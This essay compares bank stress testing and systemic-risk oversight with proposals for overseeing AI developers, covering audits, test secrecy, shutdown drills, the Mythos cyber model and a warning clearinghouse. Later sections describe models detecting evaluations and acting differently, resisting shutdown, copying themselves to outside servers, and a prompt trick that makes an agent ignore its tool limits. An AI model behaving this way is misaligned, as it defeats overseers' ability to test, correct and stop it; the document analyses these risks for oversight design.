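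The promises had no deadlines for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and accepted some, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is weaker, because CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same January date.

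The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will use. That could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter and easier to check, but an auditor who helps write a company's rules is less independent when judging them. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet every date on the list without a completed outside assessment.

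Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) observes that the FTC might still be able to punish a company for breaking its promises, because the companies made them in public. It also favours letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence, which it thinks will keep the scheme flexible. But the evidence from Gujarat and bond ratings suggests that this freedom is the Accord's weakest point.

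Cato's other questions are harder to answer because the Accord doesn't specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from government action. Without a definition of "robust", the FTC would struggle to act against a company that passed a lenient audit, though it could probably act against one that hired no auditor.

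## Stress tests: from bank capital to dangerous-capability tests

An outside auditor can check whether a company's safety controls worked last year, but not whether they would work in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. Bank regulators use stress tests to try to estimate how each bank would fare in such an emergency, and use the result to decide how much capital it must hold. Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models don't automatically trigger a requirement like this, and an example of each kind of test shows why it would be hard to make them do so.

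### One bank's test, step by step

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank has $80 billion of US government bonds, $40 billion of home mortgages and $80 billion of business loans. Under the standard US rules, the bonds count for nothing, sound mortgages for half their value, and business loans usually for their full value. The bank's $200 billion of assets comes to $100 billion after weighting. If its capital, the part of its funding that is its owners' money, is $12 billion, its capital ratio is 12%.

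Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes the usual order of events for a Microsoft research programme on testing AI. With numbers added, it goes like this:

1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario. In the severe one for 2026, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%.
2. The bank sends the Federal Reserve detailed data on its loans, securities and income.
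3. The Federal Reserve runs the data through its own models. Suppose they project $8.5 billion of losses on loans and $1.5 billion on trading, while the bank earns $4.5 billion from its ordinary business. The net loss is $5.5 billion.
4. That leaves $6.5 billion of capital, or 6.5% if the risk-weighted assets stay the same. The legal minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes.
5. The fall of 5.5 percentage points becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer", which it must hold in normal times on top of the minimum. It now needs 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%.

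The bank has 12%, so it could pay its shareholders up to $2 billion and still meet the requirement. If it drops below 10%, the rules automatically limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The real formula also adds a year of planned dividends to the buffer, sets a 2.5% minimum for the buffer, and requires extra capital from the very largest banks.

In June the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in that year's stress test would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank would stay above the minimum.

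### The same sum for an AI model

Now suppose a regulator wants to know how much damage criminals could do by using a new AI model against hospitals. Writing a scenario is easy enough: criminals try to break into 1,000 hospitals in a month. The developer can supply data too, such as the model's score on a hacking test. The regulator then needs a way to turn the score into a loss, and the simplest would be:

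expected loss = attempts × success rate × average damage

If attackers make 1,000 attempts and each successful attack does $5 million of damage, the loss is $250 million when 5% of attempts succeed and $3.55 billion when 71% do.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model is old now, but a low score may still only mean that the testers didn't know how to get the best out of a model.

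Neither figure is a success rate for attacks on real hospitals, which have staff and defences that a test may leave out. Some of the criminals would have succeeded without the model, so the regulator should subtract their attacks. Banks have decades of records on how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, but nobody has similar records on how many hospitals shut down when a model's hacking score goes up.

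Deaths are another problem, since the formula counts only dollars. A regulator could put a price on each death, as the US Department of Transportation does when it decides whether a road safety measure is worth the cost. Many people would object to doing this for a catastrophe, but the calculation would be possible. It would be harder to estimate how many people would die, or what it would cost if a developer lost control of a model altogether.

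Capital absorbs a bank's losses until it runs out, so a regulator can subtract the estimated loss and see what is left, such as a capital ratio of 6.5%. An AI regulator couldn't do this even with a good estimate of the loss. A developer's monitoring, restrictions on users and security team may prevent some of the damage, but nobody can add them up into a total from which to subtract the loss.

The last step is also missing, since no US law limits what a model may do or who may use it based on its test scores. Developers' own safety frameworks partly fill this gap, but the developers write and interpret them, which is how the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose.

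A bank regulator who is unsure about a loss can assume a larger one. This is much harder with AI because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. They think testers could still judge whether people will be able to misuse a model, if the testers are better than the likely attackers at drawing out its abilities. Testers might manage this with access to a version that has had no safety training. That isn't enough for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

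### Why investors believed the 2009 test

In early 2009 investors didn't know how much the big American banks would lose on mortgages, and the banks couldn't give a convincing answer. Regulators tested 19 of the largest institutions against a recession worse than forecasters expected. Ten needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise it. Nine got it from private investors.

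Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and that the price of insurance against a large bank's default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. He worked at the Treasury at the time, so he isn't a neutral judge of the test, but the prices support him, as does a study by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino. They found that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short but learned by how much only from the results.

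Several features made the results believable. The scenario included a further steep fall in house prices, which investors feared most. Supervisors checked the banks' data and assumptions, and published a result for each bank. The Treasury could also use the $700 billion Congress had already given it to rescue any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise capital elsewhere.

Judge considers the money critical. Regulators don't like to reveal that a bank is weak if the news could cause a panic they can't stop. With the money available, they could be strict. The money also makes the test's own contribution hard to measure. Taxpayers already had a stake in all but one of the 19 institutions when the results appeared, so the money may have reassured investors as much as the results did.

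The most useful lesson for AI is probably that officials who test a model need to know beforehand what they will do if it turns out to be dangerous. Otherwise, they will be tempted not to look very hard. They might need an agreed way to restrict some of a model's uses, and a way to warn the owners of vulnerable software before criminals hear about a flaw. The worldwide shutdown of Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen without such plans. A regulator with milder options could find problems more often without having to resort to a shutdown.

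### Banks that passed and then failed

European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found that seven needed a total of €3.5 billion in extra capital. Ireland's two largest banks passed. Four months later the Irish government asked for an international bailout, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks. In the 2011 test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia finished with a capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. France, Belgium and Luxembourg had to rescue it that October.

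Both tests were mild on the risk that worried investors most, that a European government might default on its bonds. Regulators may have found it awkward to assume a default in public. They also had no common European fund to rescue the banks that failed, so Judge's argument about the 2009 test may help explain why these tests were so mild.

An American stress test had already failed. During the 2000s a federal agency used it to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market. The government had to take control of both in September 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, examines how the agency modelled ordinary 30-year mortgages. The agency left the model and its settings unchanged the whole time the rule was in force, although the mortgage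 market was changing quickly. Its house-price scenario was also too mild.

More recently, the Federal Reserve's scenarios didn't test for rising interest rates. Rates normally fall in a recession, and the severe scenario for 2022 followed that pattern. But rates rose sharply that year, which helped cause Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had joined the group of large banks too recently to take part in the test. Even if it had taken part, the test wouldn't have exposed its main weakness, its bond holdings, because bonds gain value when rates fall.

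The 2025 and 2026 scenarios have the same gap. In both, the interest rate on three-month government debt falls to 0.1%, and longer-term rates fall too. A bank with a lot of long-term bonds can therefore look safer in the test than it would if rates went up. The Federal Reserve has tried other scenarios, including a recession with high inflation, but it didn't use the results to set capital requirements.

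An AI test can miss a danger in the same way. A regulator who tested whether every model could help with biological weapons would learn little about whether groups of agents might work together against their instructions. The best protection is to change the scenarios often and include some that seem unlikely. This is easier when no money depends on the result.

### Banks that measured their own risk

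Large banks can use their own models to decide how much weight some of their loans get when calculating the capital they must hold. Regulators allowed this under Basel II, an international agreement, because they thought banks' understanding of their borrowers would produce better weights than any general formula.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested the idea in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks moved to their own models in stages, so some loans came under the new system while others were still under the old one. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, yet the banks held less capital against them.

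The banks seem to have known that their models understated the risk. They charged higher interest on the loans that the models rated as safer, which makes sense only if they thought those loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. If the models had been wrong by honest mistake, the banks would have charged lower interest on those loans.

Investigators could look for the same kind of mismatch at an AI company. Suppose a developer tells officials that a new model poses little risk, but allows only a few of its own engineers to use it and keeps it off the internet. Those precautions may be a better guide to what the developer believes than its report is.

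Banks also game tests that the regulator runs. Barr gives the example of "macro hedges", short-term contracts that some banks bought in the late 2010s and that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts soon expired, and renewing them in a real downturn would have been far too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

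Marcia Cornett and colleagues found a smaller trick. Banks facing a test paid shareholders less than similar untested banks did in the quarter before it, but more in other quarters. Neither trick made the tests worthless, since the banks still had to meet demanding capital requirements. Both show how much effort firms will put into looking good on a particular day.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

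For years banks complained that the Federal Reserve's stress test was subjective and hard to predict, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued. They had a reasonable case. US agencies normally have to publish a binding rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but the Fed decided how many billions of dollars of capital each bank needed using a calculation that banks couldn't fully see and outsiders couldn't check for mistakes.

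The Federal Reserve had already promised changes, and in October 2025 it released its models for comment in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, later called the old system "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). She argued that the changes would help the public understand the process and make it easier for banks to plan.

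Barr voted against the proposal. He had already compared it to handing out exam questions in advance, and Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gives ten objections. Some of the main ones are:

- Banks will buy more of whatever the models treat too kindly. If they all do it, they will all be exposed to the same shock.
- Banks will complain when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them, so each round of comments will push capital down.
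- Officials will put off updating a model if every important change needs a public consultation.
- Banks will copy the Federal Reserve's models and invest less in their own, which could leave everyone with the same blind spots.

He also calculated that new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected its changes to the model for banks' income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the banks' own estimates.

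The kind of delay he worried about soon occurred. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve left every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected that the requirements no longer reflected the risks the banks were taking. The banks still took that year's test, but the results didn't change how much capital they had to hold.

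*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve approved the final rules on September 30 by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and any important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that costs a bank more will count. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will set each bank's buffer from the average of its last two results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the changes should roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on the total.

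Averaging makes the buffer slower to reflect new risk. If a bank takes more risk and its projected loss rises from 3 points to 6, its buffer will be 4.5 points for the first year. For the bank in the earlier example, that is $1.5 billion less capital than it would need based on the latest test alone.

Barr cast the only vote against the overhaul. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, went further and said the Federal Reserve should stop using such a hollow exercise to set capital. On December 3, the banks' trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit over the stress tests, Jon Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

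It is too early to know who was right. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test gives Barr some support because the agency had published it in full, as Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) stressed in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*. But a secret model would also have failed if nobody had updated it. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes supporters of publication as arguing that examiners can counter gaming by watching for suspicious changes in what a bank owns and making it hold more capital if necessary. That argument is less convincing because the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

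Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set capital requirements high enough to make up for the lost buffer. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models secret and try whatever scenarios it liked, because the results would not directly set any bank's requirement. The drawback is that capital would match each bank's risks less closely.

AI regulators face the same choice but can make it at the start. As long as a test only informs officials, they can keep the questions secret and change them every month. Once a score decides whether a company may sell its product, the company will want to see how officials calculated it, and a court may well agree that it should. Congress would have to decide how much secrecy to allow in a test with legal force. A sensible compromise might be to publish the method and the pass mark, keep the current questions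 secret, and release questions after officials stop using them so that outsiders can judge how good they were.

### Tests that an AI model can't prepare for

Nathan Barnard, who has studied bank stress tests as a guide for regulating AI, argues that the details of tests should stay secret so that developers can't design a model to pass them. The Federal Reserve's new rules have made central banks a weaker example of such secrecy than they were when Barnard wrote, but the reason for secrecy is if anything stronger in AI. If test questions get onto the internet, they can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, even if nobody meant to cheat.

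Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because AI models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. A bank can prepare for a scenario only if it knows roughly what is in it, and it has to buy hedges, which cost money and leave records that an examiner can find. A model that has never seen the questions can still infer from its situation that it is probably being tested, and then act more carefully. Testers therefore have to make the test look like ordinary work as well as keep it secret, which is expensive and may become harder as models improve.

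Barnett and Thiergart discuss testing a model by putting it in a situation where it could apparently do harm unnoticed. The testers learn something important if the model does the harm, but if it behaves well, they can't tell whether it is trustworthy or has recognized the test.

Chris Hughes's plan for resident supervisors at AI companies combines secret scenarios with a shutdown drill, in which the company would have to show that it can turn a system off. The drill would make a better stress test than most because the result doesn't depend on guessing how much damage a model might do. Supervisors could order a shutdown without warning, time how long it takes for every copy to stop, and require a fix if the company exceeds a set limit.

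A drill would mainly test the company's people and equipment. The model might cooperate in a drill and resist in a real emergency, and nobody can switch off a copy that someone has already stolen or downloaded. A failed drill would still be a useful warning, because a company that can't stop a cooperative model couldn't stop one that resists.

Regulators could also borrow the reverse stress test, which begins with a failure and works backwards to what could have caused it. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, thinks bank supervisors should use these tests more. At an AI company, the exercise might start with a model that has copied itself to an outside server. Staff would list every safeguard that must have failed for that to happen, then check whether each one exists. They wouldn't need to estimate the cost of the damage or how likely it was.

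The centre also recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models and run their tests at the same time. For AI, that would mean government testers design their own evaluations rather than repeat the developer's. If the two sides got very different scores for the same AI model, at least one of them could improve its testing.

### Who should run them

In an interview with the podcast host Aaron, Barnard also suggested that an AI regulator, like a central bank, should employ technical experts and be protected from day-to-day politics. Central banks were able to act quickly in the financial crisis without waiting for new laws. Protection from politics would be hard to copy in the United States, for the reasons that led Mark Thomas to rely on his self-regulator's board instead.

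Barnard also noticed that the major central banks all adopted fairly demanding stress tests after 2008. They didn't compete by offering easier ones, even though banks do move business to countries with looser rules. This gives some hope that one country could start testing AI models seriously without driving every developer abroad. It isn't strong evidence, because those central banks had all just been through the same crisis. Governments haven't had an AI disaster on that scale, and they disagree about how likely one is.

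Barnard thinks the comparison between the two industries is reasonable but doesn't want to overstate it, and sees most of its value in showing how complicated regulation works in practice. Barnard also expects the comparison to be less useful if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly. An annual test like the banks' would then be out of date within weeks.

### Should AI companies hold capital?

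Banks must hold capital against risky loans, and perhaps AI companies should hold it against risky models. A former bank trader who now works on explainable AI has sketched a scheme in which developers would set aside a share of what each model earns. The share would depend on how powerful the model was and how well anyone could verify its behaviour. It might be 1% to 3% for a narrow system whose outputs are mostly provable, and 20% to 35% or more for a very capable model whose reasoning nobody can check.

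If each model earned $10 billion a year, the developer would set aside $100 million to $300 million for the first and $2 billion to $3.5 billion for the second. This would give the developer a strong reason to make a model easier to verify before selling it widely. Investors would also see the cost in the company's accounts, whereas today they may see nothing until something goes wrong. The charge has an advantage over a fine because it applies before any damage occurs.

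But a bank can lend out its owners' money like any other funds, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Banks need a capital rule because they prefer to borrow most of the money they use. AI companies raise a lot of their money by selling shares, as Anthropic did with its $81 billion offering in November, so some of them could probably meet a bank-style requirement without changing anything. What the trader describes is closer to the bond that a US coal company must post before it digs, so that there is money to restore the land if the company disappears.

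A fund like that could help with moderate harm. $3.5 billion would pay for 700 attacks on hospitals at $5 million each. It would cover very little of the cost of a pandemic, and no amount of money would help if people permanently lost control of an AI system. Bank capital works partly because a bank's losses are financial, so the owners' money can replace what the bank has lost.

The charge would also depend on an estimate of how risky a model is, and developers would have the same reason as the German banks to keep that estimate low. A regulator could reduce the temptation by charging every powerful model the same rate, but then developers could not lower their charge by making their models safer.

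Basing the charge on revenue also means that a company would set nothing aside for a model it uses only internally, because that model earns nothing directly. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face came from internal training and testing, and the proposal would have charged OpenAI nothing for those tests. Basing the charge on computing power would close this gap, although computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

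### What companies build in order to be tested

The strongest argument for stress tests may be that they require banks to understand their own finances, which is useful even if the scenarios are wrong. To take part, a bank must know what it owns, who owes it money and how its income would change in a recession. Before 2008, some large banks couldn't work this out quickly. Barr says that big banks have since become much better at measuring and managing their risks, and that their capital has risen from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. He partly credits the stress test, but other rules also became stricter in those years, so nobody can say exactly how much the test contributed.

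Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could also block a bank's payments to shareholders for poor capital planning, even if the bank had enough capital. It did this in 2014 to Citigroup, whose capital stayed above the minimum in the test, because it didn't trust the bank's ability to estimate losses across its worldwide business. Banks disliked this review of their planning because it relied on officials' judgment, and the Federal Reserve moved it into ordinary supervision when it created the stress capital buffer.

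That judgment about planning would be easier to apply to AI than the capital calculation. A supervisor could pick a day at random and ask a developer for a list of every agent running on its systems, what each one had permission to do, and who would notice if it did anything else. The supervisor could fail the developer without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If OpenAI had had to answer such questions every few months, its agents might still have surprised it, but it would have had a better chance of understanding their strange traffic within days.

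## Systemic-risk monitoring: the Mythos episode and plans for an AI early-warning system

A stress test shows how one bank would cope with a recession, but much of the damage in 2008 came from links between firms that had looked sound individually. Governments responded by creating committees to watch the financial system as a whole. In April 2026, members of the American committee faced a danger from outside finance when Anthropic built a model that could find flaws in software used by nearly every bank.

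### Tools for a whole industry

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), established in 2009, brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It can make recommendations but cannot issue binding orders. In the United States, the Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue recommendations to EU governments, which must act on them or explain why they haven't. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, can order other regulators to act.

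Some banks are so large and connected that their failure could bring down others. Each year the FSB lists about 30 of them, based on their size, links to other institutions, complexity, business abroad and how hard they would be to replace. International rules make these banks hold extra capital of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. They must also write "living wills", plans for closing them down in an orderly way.

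Regulators can also respond to a lending boom. If debt grows much faster than the economy, many banks are probably making bad loans at the same time, so officials raise every bank's capital requirement and lower it again when the losses arrive. The usual guide is the credit gap, meaning private debt as a percentage of GDP minus its long-run trend. The international formula starts the buffer at a gap of 2 percentage points and stops at a gap of 10:

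buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. Officials can depart from the formula. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic.

The best evidence for this kind of buffer comes from Spain, which from 2000 made banks set aside more in good years against future losses. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina (2017) compared banks that the rule affected to different degrees. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased a bank's lending to companies by about 9 percentage points, and those companies kept more of their workers. Spain still had a severe banking crisis, because the losses were far larger than the buffers.

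### The American record on designating firms

The US council can also put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability. It has used this power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge in Washington ruled in its favor. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and that it had wrongly ignored what designation would cost the company. The council released GE Capital that June, after the company had sold most of its lending businesses. It released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no companies on the list.

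The council made designation easier in 2023, then proposed on March 30, 2026 to reverse part of that change. Mehta takes this as a sign that even well-established designation schemes depend on who is in power.

The council couldn't designate a company like Anthropic anyway, because the law covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial business. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but the MetLife case shows that it should avoid requiring officials to estimate how likely an AI developer is to cause a disaster, since nobody knows that probability. A law that listed observable features, such as computing power or the number of hospitals that rely on a model, would be easier to defend in court.

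### Mythos, from April to October

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. In one example from Anthropic's testing, a hacker's website could read data from another site open in the same browser, such as the victim's bank. Anthropic gave access only to a small group, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure important software before other companies built similar models.

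The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television and said the two had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole financial system and weren't just continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

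All the banks at the meeting were on regulators' lists of systemically important institutions. These lists helped officials know whom to call on short notice. But an attacker might prefer a smaller bank with weaker defences, and trouble at a smaller bank can spread, as it did from Silicon Valley Bank.

The Bank of Canada also met the country's main banks on April 10, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with banks and insurers. Hassett said the same day that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had already decided to limit the release, so the arrangement was voluntary.

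A week later, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should build, check and monitor mathematical models. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies called generative AI and AI agents "novel and rapidly evolving" and excluded both from the new guidance. They also said examiners won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, and promised to ask for comments soon on how banks use AI. A commentary in American Banker objected that the exclusion left bankers to work out the risks of AI agents by themselves.

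The omission matters less for Mythos than the timing suggests, because the guidance covers models that a bank uses, and a bank can be harmed by a model it has never used. But the omission did leave banks and examiners without shared guidance on AI agents just as banks began using one on their own systems.

In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators wanted to give the banks time to fix the flaws Mythos had found. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that hundreds of his staff were working on it full time. The OCC was running its own trial of Mythos, and people familiar with the matter said that examiners were still discussing cybersecurity with the banks. The pause seems reasonable, since the same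 engineers would have had to prepare for the examiners and repair the software, but it also meant fewer independent checks when the banks' defences mattered most.

The restricted release didn't last long. A June 3 letter to Bessent on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) raised concerns about banks' cybersecurity. By then, Anthropic had announced that customers would get "Mythos-class" models within weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the subjects of the export-control dispute, came out in June.

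Andrew Bailey, who heads both the FSB and the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers at the end of August. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey described AI's effect on cyberattacks as the most immediate concern for the financial system and said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. According to the FSB's (2026) summary of the letter, Bailey asked governments to support safe model releases as a priority, while the board considered what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". He also worried that investors were borrowing heavily to buy expensive shares amid optimism about AI. Financial regulators are much better equipped for that danger, since they can limit borrowing and require banks to hold more capital.

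On October 15 the FSB published its final advice on how financial firms should use AI. The June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contained 12 practices on subjects such as board oversight, data, testing and outside suppliers, and described them as a "menu" rather than an international standard. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version added stronger advice on AI agents, calling on firms to set clear triggers for when an agent has to ask a person for approval and to oversee agents more closely where the risk is higher.

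The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like people. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. This is good advice for managing a bank's own agents, but it does little to protect the bank from criminals who use agents to attack it.

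### What could financial authorities make anyone do?

| Authority | What it can require of a bank | What it can require of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC | Repairs, more capital, limits on growth | Access to examine certain services it provides to banks |
| EU financial supervisors | Security tests, incident reports and, in the last resort, dropping a supplier | Information and inspections, if they have designated it as critical |
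| UK financial regulators | Similar measures | Information and compliance with rules on resilience, if the Treasury has designated it as critical |
| Financial Stability Board | Nothing | Nothing |

The last column covers technology suppliers, which regulators had begun worrying about before Mythos. In October 2025 the FSB examined financial firms' dependence on a few outside providers (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). It also found that many authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the weaknesses AI creates, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

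The EU has the most developed rules. Since January 2025 its Digital Operational Resilience Act has let supervisors designate technology companies that the financial industry depends on. They can demand documents from a designated company, inspect it and recommend changes. If it withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can't fine it for rejecting a recommendation, but national regulators can eventually tell banks to stop using the company.

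The first EU list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, and banks often buy other developers' models through cloud companies, so supervisors can already reach part of the AI supply chain. They could ask a cloud company what its bank customers would do if a particular model stopped working overnight, as happened in the Fable 5 shutdown.

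Britain's scheme also began in January 2025. The Treasury chooses which companies it covers, and financial regulators can then set rules for them, investigate them and restrict the services they provide to financial firms. A year later the Treasury hadn't chosen any, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act and another law let the OCC examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks (OCC, 2026). An examiner might use this power to look at an AI model that a bank buys. The power probably doesn't extend to inspecting how the developer trains its models or deciding who else can have them.

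Even a full set of designations would have done little about Mythos. Supplier rules protect a bank from the failure of a company it depends on, but the danger in April was that someone would use a model to attack banks that might not be the developer's customers. Financial officials could warn the banks and make them repair their systems, but they had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation for everything else. The government used trade law when it restricted the company's models in June.

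### A clearinghouse for warnings about AI

Someone also has to notice when several AI developers have the same problem, and neither bank supervisors nor the labs are well placed to do so. Mehta's July 2026 proposal would give that job to a government clearinghouse. The proposal covers models that labs use internally, partly because existing rules mostly apply when a company releases a product.

The first of its two layers sends warnings to people who can act on them. A company's own testers, outside researchers or government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and hidden flaws in a model's training. A coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree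 in advance on how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from the network, and on when to involve the National Security Council.

The second layer scores each model and ties stricter controls to worse scores. Mehta uses three measures:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** estimates how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach.
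- **Cumulative red-team hours** counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses. An hour counts for less if the tester is close to the company or has limited access.
- **The alignment robustness score**, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it unfamiliar tasks.

Labs with the largest overall footprint would face stricter requirements, as banks on the FSB's list do. They would also need plans for safely shutting down or retiring a dangerous model, the equivalent of banks' living wills. Mehta thinks this has become more urgent because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitments in its safety policy with roadmaps and risk reports.

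In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would handle the technical work. Neither can require companies to report, so Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot. Mehta hasn't yet tested the scheme, and would begin with exercises that measure outcomes such as how long it takes to sort a report and how many companies adopt the fix.

### Following one warning

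Mehta works out the scores for an imaginary Model X, a research agent that about 400 of a lab's staff use. Suppose that a tester there also finds a way of wording requests that makes Model X ignore the limits on its tools. The warning might travel like this:

1. **The report.** The lab sends the coordinator transcripts of the trick, along with details of where it uses the model and how it secures it.
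2. **Possible harm.** Training took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. The coordinator puts the model's independence at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the lab hasn't fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so the coordinator takes the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵.
3. **Testing.** Experts have spent 1,680 hours attacking the model, but 1,200 of those came from the lab's own team. After weighting, only 588 hours count, and the strictest tier requires 1,000.
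4. **Robustness.** The model scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because its safe behaviour breaks down during long tasks.
5. **Controls.** The lab has to restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to the system that feeds code into the company's products. It can't give the model more users or tools until an independent evaluation is complete.
6. **Other labs.** The coordinator asks other developers to try the same trick. It works at a second lab, which counts as a correlation signal, so the expert group warns the whole industry and helps to develop a fix.

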